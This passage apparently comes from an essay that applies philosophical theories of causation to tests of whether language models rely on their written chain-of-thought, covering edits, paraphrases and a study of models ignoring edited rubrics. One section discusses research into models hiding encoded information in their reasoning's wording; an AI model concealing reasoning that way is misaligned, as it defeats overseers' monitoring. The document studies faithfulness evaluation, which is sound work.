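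They argue that equations alone give the wrong verdict in some cases. In one, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which has the same form as Y = T or S. The 2005 definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, just as it counts lightning as a cause of the forest fire, but most people don't think the antidote is a cause. The situation that would reveal the antidote's effect has poison and no antidote. The poison makes it less normal than the actual situation, but the lack of an antidote makes it more normal, so the two can't be ranked and the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

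When the earlier steps are right, a self-check is in the same position as the antidote. The answer will be right if the earlier steps contain no error or if the check corrects any error they contain. The revealing situation has an error and no check. If the model seldom makes errors on such problems and seldom writes checks, this situation can't be ranked against the actual one by normality, and the check isn't a cause. But if the model usually makes an error and writes a check about half the time, the revealing situation is at least as normal as the actual one, and the check is a cause.

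Halpern and Hitchcock also offer a solution that doesn't need a ranking. They add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. For a trace, the corresponding variable is whether the check corrected an error. A check that found nothing to correct has the same role as the ready but idle backup in the toy model, so the definition doesn't count it as a cause. This result fits a model that takes its answer from the earlier steps, but not one that copies the answer from the last line of the check, because the check then contributes to the answer even if it corrects nothing.

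The normality condition can also exclude causes that a tester would want to find. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but a situation without oxygen is so abnormal that only the match counts as a cause under the condition. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would count too. Suppose a model writes the same kind of calculation for every problem of some type and can't answer without it. A trace that lacks the calculation is abnormal, so the calculation doesn't count as a cause, even though deleting it changes the answer.

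A referee raised a similar worry about events whose absence would be unusual. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that it is right to treat all contributing factors equally when describing the underlying causal structure, but that judgments about actual causes should be selective. Someone asking whether a model used a step needs to treat all the factors equally, so normality is more useful for choosing test conditions than for deciding which steps to exclude.

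### Whether the tester chooses the verdict

One objection to a contextual account is that it lets the investigator decide what caused what. For a duplicate step, a tester who keeps the earlier steps intact finds an effect of 0, and one who damages them finds an effect of 1. If both report only whether the step "caused" the answer, they contradict each other about the same run.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms make judgments of actual causation partly subjective and dependent on context. People's causal judgments do seem to depend on norms. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, leaving her with none when she needs to write down a message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for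 the assistant, although the problem would not have occurred unless both had taken a pen.

Their defence is that the equations remain objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that a ranking needs reasons. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to justify the norms behind the claim. Likewise, the two testers stop contradicting each other once each states the background conditions of the test. One says the step had no effect on an immediate answer when the earlier steps were intact, and the other says it had a large effect when someone had shifted the earlier numbers by up to 3. Anyone with access to the model can check both claims.

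Testers should justify the background they use as well as state it. A model would hardly ever write a trace in which every earlier number is slightly wrong. To learn whether self-checks protect a model's answers in ordinary use, testers could collect traces in which the model made a mistake by itself and then wrote a check, and alter the check. They should also choose the background before seeing the results, because it would otherwise be easy to pick one that gives the result they prefer.

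Even a well-justified background doesn't show what happened in the original run. A working duplicate and an idle backup give the same four results in the True-Thinking test, so the tester would say the same about both. A normality ranking could distinguish them only if the tester had a reason to consider one more normal, and that reason would not be evidence about which the model had used.

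## Paraphrases, and edits that imply a different answer

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased traces to look for encoded reasoning, which is information a model might hide in its wording. They suggest that a model might pack extra information into its phrasing if training rewards right answers and indirectly favours brevity, or might disguise certain content if training penalises it. Paraphrasing should remove the hidden information, so accuracy would fall if that information explained why traces improve accuracy.

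A language model reworded the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the model under test wrote the rest and answered. The paraphrasing model wasn't given the question, which might have led it to steer the text towards the right answer. The researchers didn't reword whole traces, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer and a paraphrase would keep it. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost every task and for almost every length of reworded text. The researchers conclude that the phrasing of the reasoning is unlikely to carry the information behind the gains in accuracy.

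An unchanged answer after a paraphrase does not show whether a model uses the content of its trace. A model that relies on the content should give the same answer, because the paraphrase preserves the content, but so should a model that ignores its trace. A tester who counted every unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning would penalize models that, like a human reader, rely on the meaning of the trace.

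The result also doesn't rule out hidden information. The model wrote the rest of each trace itself, so it could have encoded the information again. The trace's content and the hidden code might each have been enough to produce the answer. And Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, as happened on LogiQA when they removed the trace.

### What each edit compares

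We can distinguish these tests by stating what each compares the original trace with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a proposal by Jonathan Schaffer (2005) that causal claims have the four-part form "*c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**". Earlier proposals added an alternative only to the cause or only to the effect.

Suppose a car takes a bend at 60 miles an hour and skids. It would have held the road at 30, but it would also have skidded at 70. Driving at 60 rather than 30 caused the car to skid rather than hold the road, but driving at 60 rather than 70 did not. The two claims are compatible, but "the speed caused the skid" doesn't specify which speed is being compared with 60.

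The same form fits edits to a trace. Filler appears twice in the table because testers use it to ask two different questions.

| Edit | Alternatives for the cause | Alternatives for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The remaining steps rather than nothing | The original answer rather than another |
| Filler, to test extra computation | Filler rather than nothing | A right answer rather than a wrong one |
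| Filler, to test the reasoning | The reasoning rather than filler | The original answer rather than another |
| Corruption | The original step rather than a wrong one | The original answer rather than another |
| Paraphrase | The original wording rather than other wording | A right answer rather than a wrong one |

Some apparent conflicts then disappear. On AQuA, removing the trace changed most answers, but rewording it hardly affected accuracy. Both results fit a model that needs the content of its reasoning but not the exact words. Cox and colleagues' two results on Anachronisms are also compatible, because one compares the reasoning with no reasoning and the other with reasoning for a different answer.

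The two filler tests don't conflict either, because they measure different things: the value of extra computation and the effect of losing the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies the second test only to questions that contain a hint and whose traces another metric has already classed as unfaithful. The hint stays in the prompt after the filler replaces the trace. If the hint alone is enough to produce the answer, the test will show no effect whether or not the model used its reasoning.

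Describing a corruption as "a wrong step" is too vague, because different mistakes can have different effects. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a causal claim involving a whole class of alternatives is well defined only if all or none of them are suitably related to the alternative effects. If changing 12 to 13 changes a model's answer but changing 12 to 1,200 makes the model correct the line, there is no single result for "12 rather than another number". Truncation avoids this problem because it inserts nothing. *LIFT* uses truncation as an independent check because an unnatural replacement step can itself distort the text and answer that follow.

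Stating the alternatives doesn't solve preemption. If a backup would produce the same answer without the written reasoning, removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer. Removing the idle backup doesn't change it either, so the comparison doesn't distinguish the cause from the backup.

### Varying how the cause occurs

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) asks whether changing how, when or whether the cause occurs would change how, when or whether the effect occurs, rather than only whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. One event influences another if a substantial range of fairly small changes to the first would lead to a range of different versions of the second. For Lewis, an event is a cause if it influences the effect directly or through a chain of such influences.

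Suzy's throw passes this test. If her rock were heavier, or she aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would shatter differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would make almost no difference, because his rock arrives too late. Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis can ignore the tiny gravitational pull of Billy's rock on Suzy's.

A tester can change the content of a step in a trace and check whether the answer changes to match. Suppose the question is how many lamps are in 12 boxes of 3, and the model writes 12 × 3 = 36. The tester changes the line to 13 × 3, removes the product and lets the model continue.

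| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 39 | The model followed the altered line |
| 36 | The model repaired the error, or the text was idle |
| Anything else | The edit disrupted the calculation |

Suppose that in 100 runs the model answers 39 in 60 runs, 36 in 25 runs and something else in 15. A test that records only whether the answer changed would show a change in 75% of runs, but only 60% of the answers match the altered line. The tester can then try 11 × 3 and 14 × 3. If the answers become 33 and 42, disruption is very unlikely to explain the pattern. Lewis limits his account to deterministic laws, so applying it to frequencies like these extends it.

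If the edit triggers repair, the test can't show that the original line influenced the answer. A model that recomputes from the 12 in the question answers 36 for every altered line, even if it would have worked from the original line. Lewis discusses a case with the same structure, which he takes from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist who can read Jones's brain wants him to act in a certain way. Jones is about to act that way by himself, so she does nothing, but she would have taken control if he had been about to do anything else. Jones's brain state causes his action, but changing that state would not change the action.

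Lewis answers by looking at a later stage, when the neuroscientist has read Jones's brain and decided not to intervene. Jones's initial state influences the situation at this stage, and changing that situation without changing her decision would change what Jones does. These two steps form a causal chain from his initial state to his action, although the state has no direct influence on the action. Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, uses cases of this kind against Lewis's theory.

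The counterpart for a language model would be to change the number after the model has checked it, which Kang and colleagues may have done by intervening in the middle layers. Someone who edits only the text has to make the model less likely to repair the edit. Changing 12 to 13 is a poor choice if 12 also appears in the question. An intermediate result that appears nowhere else and takes several steps to recalculate is a better target, preferably replaced with an on-policy mistake.

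### Influence without use

Even a clear match between edits and answers has limits as evidence that a model uses its written reasoning. Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, influence, and effluence*, argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. In his example, Pam has a single button and Bob has a switchboard with many controls. Pam presses her button and electrocutes Vic while Bob just watches. Bob could have changed the shock in countless ways by acting differently, so what he does has great influence on it in Lewis's sense. But Pam, not Bob, caused the shock, although she had few ways to vary it. Schaffer also makes Bob a backup who would act a millisecond after Pam failed to, which reduces her influence to almost nothing.

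Replacing a sentence in a trace can change the model's answer even if the original sentence played no part in it. In the earlier cinema example, four friends each spend £13, and the fifth step says that the cinema is near the station. If a tester replaces that step with "A fifth friend joins them", the model may change its answer from £52 to £65 because the new sentence implies another £13.

One might reply that the new sentence is too different from the old one to count. Schaffer anticipates this reply, calls it ad hoc, and says that one can redesign Bob's controls to respond to tiny movements. For traces, the reply is better justified if the tester decides beforehand to change only the value of a quantity that the step already states. That rule excludes the fifth friend but allows 13 × 3.

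A step can also be like Pam's button. The line "Now add the two totals" might prompt a calculation but have no close variants that imply other answers. If the model would have added the totals anyway, changing or deleting the line has no effect, even if the line prompted the addition in the original run.

Schaffer concludes that accounts of causation need to include the physical process connecting cause and effect. The current that electrocuted Vic came from Pam's button. The corresponding evidence in a language model would come from tracing the computation from the written step to the answer, which requires access to the model's internals.

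### Editing checklists and program traces

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a large test in which they predicted the new answers. They were interested in systems that fill in a rubric or checklist before deciding, where a teacher or doctor might correct an item and expect the decision to change accordingly.

Their study first appeared in March 2026, and the revised version covers 12 models and four benchmarks. In each benchmark, a fixed rule determines the answer from what the model has written. On RiceChem, for example, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against six to eight true-or-false items, whose weights determine the score. On CRUXEval, the model records each variable's value as a short program runs, then gives the program's output.

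The researchers first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own structure. They then changed correct structures to imply a different answer, corrected wrong ones, and asked for the answer again with the question unchanged. They used the models' most probable output each time. The table averages the results for individual models.

| Benchmark | What the model writes before answering | Answer fits its own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
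|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Marking rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | Answers to questions about a factual claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | Query for checking a statement against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | Record of a program's variables | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues subtract the last column from the first and treat the difference as a sign of unfaithfulness. But a model can show this gap without bypassing the structure. Suppose a model always works from the structure but makes random mistakes in 20% of its calculations. Its answer fits its own structure 80% of the time and fits both structures 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points. On RiceChem, Llama-3.1 70B followed the edited rubric more often than its own (77% against 70%) but still has a gap of 6 points.

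The TabFact figures are also hard to interpret because only two verdicts are possible. A model that guessed would match the edited query half the time, about as often as these models did. An answer of 39 in the lamp example is much more informative because a model would rarely produce it by chance.

The CRUXEval results are better evidence that some models stop following an edited structure. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own record 74% of the time but matched the edited record only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger coding models calculate the output directly from the program and its input. Suppose a program doubles its input and adds 1. For an input of 3, the model writes that the doubled value is 6 and gives 7. If a tester changes the 6 to 8, a model that follows the record gives 9, while a model that recalculates from the program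 still gives 7, the correct output. The model may recalculate only because the edited record no longer matches the program, so the 17% doesn't show how often it used its own unedited record.

Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than they followed corrections. This is surprising if repair alone explains the failures, because a correction agrees with the question and gives the model nothing to repair. But the two rates come from different questions. Corrections were possible only where the model had written a wrong structure, and on those questions its silent answer was probably wrong more often too.

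### Making models follow the edit

In another experiment, eight models passed their structures to an external program that calculated the answer. In most cases, this reduced the gap to less than 3 percentage points. Somov and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier failures came from difficulty with the calculation, but that on CRUXEval, capable models had been bypassing the record. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the program both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the question. The model only has to copy the edited structure. This is a practical way to make the structure control the answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers without the program.

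Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told Qwen3 8B that someone might have edited the structure and that it should treat the structure as the ultimate authority. The share of cases in which its answers fitted both structures rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. They also trained the model to prefer answers that followed an edit over those that ignored it. After this training, the share rose to 73% on RiceChem but barely changed from the original 31% on AVeriTeC, at 29%, although accuracy there rose from 63% to 92%.

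A teacher who wants to correct a rubric needs to know whether the model follows the correction. The result is less useful for investigating an ordinary run, because training a model to follow edited text teaches it what to do when the text and the question conflict, and in an ordinary run they usually agree.

### When both sources agree

In a case Lewis credits to Bas van Fraassen, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. The soldiers know that they must obey the major if the orders conflict. They would have advanced if either officer had been silent, but Lewis says they advance because of the major's order. Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) introduced this kind of case, called trumping because one cause overrides the other without necessarily interrupting it.

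Lewis gave up an earlier answer to preemption because of trumping. He had compared Suzy's throw with a similar throw in a situation without Billy, where the shattering does depend on Suzy. The same comparison would wrongly count the sergeant's order as a cause, because that order would be enough if the major were absent. A test that gives a model only its trace, or only the question, has the same weakness. It shows what each source can do alone, but not which one the model uses when it has both.

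Influence does distinguish the officers. If the major had shouted "Retreat!" while the sergeant shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have retreated. Changing only the sergeant's order would have made no difference. Similarly, suppose the trace contains 13 × 3 but the question specifies 12 boxes. If the model answers 39, the trace seems to take precedence, as the major's order did, and if it answers 36, the question seems to.

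This inference assumes that the source that wins a conflict also produces the answer when there is no conflict. A model could work in several ways:

| How the model works | What produced the original 36 | Answer after the edit to 13 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It always works from the trace | The trace | 39 |
| It works from the question unless the trace disagrees, then follows the trace | The question | 39 |
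| It works from both, and the trace decides conflicts | Both | 39 |
| It works from the trace unless the question disagrees, then follows the question | The trace | 36 |

The first three mechanisms give the same answer after the edit, although they produced the original answer from different sources. The last mechanism reverses the expected result, because the model answers from the question when it conflicts with the trace but answered from the trace when the two agreed. Kang and colleagues' attention experiment suggests that GPT-OSS-20B worked roughly like this on one step of its addition traces.

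Philosophers also disagree about whether trumping counts as preemption when the sources agree. In *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein imagines a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first command it received that day. Someone sends a lock command at 6 am and another at noon. If the safe selects the first command at 6 am and disables the second, this is early preemption. If it waits until midnight to check which came first, she argues, both commands are complete causes and the locking is overdetermined, even though the safe gives one command priority. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to count trumping as preemption.

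On Bernstein's account, the rule for conflicts doesn't settle the matter, because the same rule can operate early or late. To find out when a language model selects between the trace and the question, researchers could leave the two in agreement and change the model's internal representation of one of them at successive layers. If the model selects the trace early, changing the representation of the question after that point should have no effect, but changing that of the trace should still alter the answer. If changing either representation alone has no effect but changing both does, the answer was probably overdetermined, provided that changing one didn't activate a backup.
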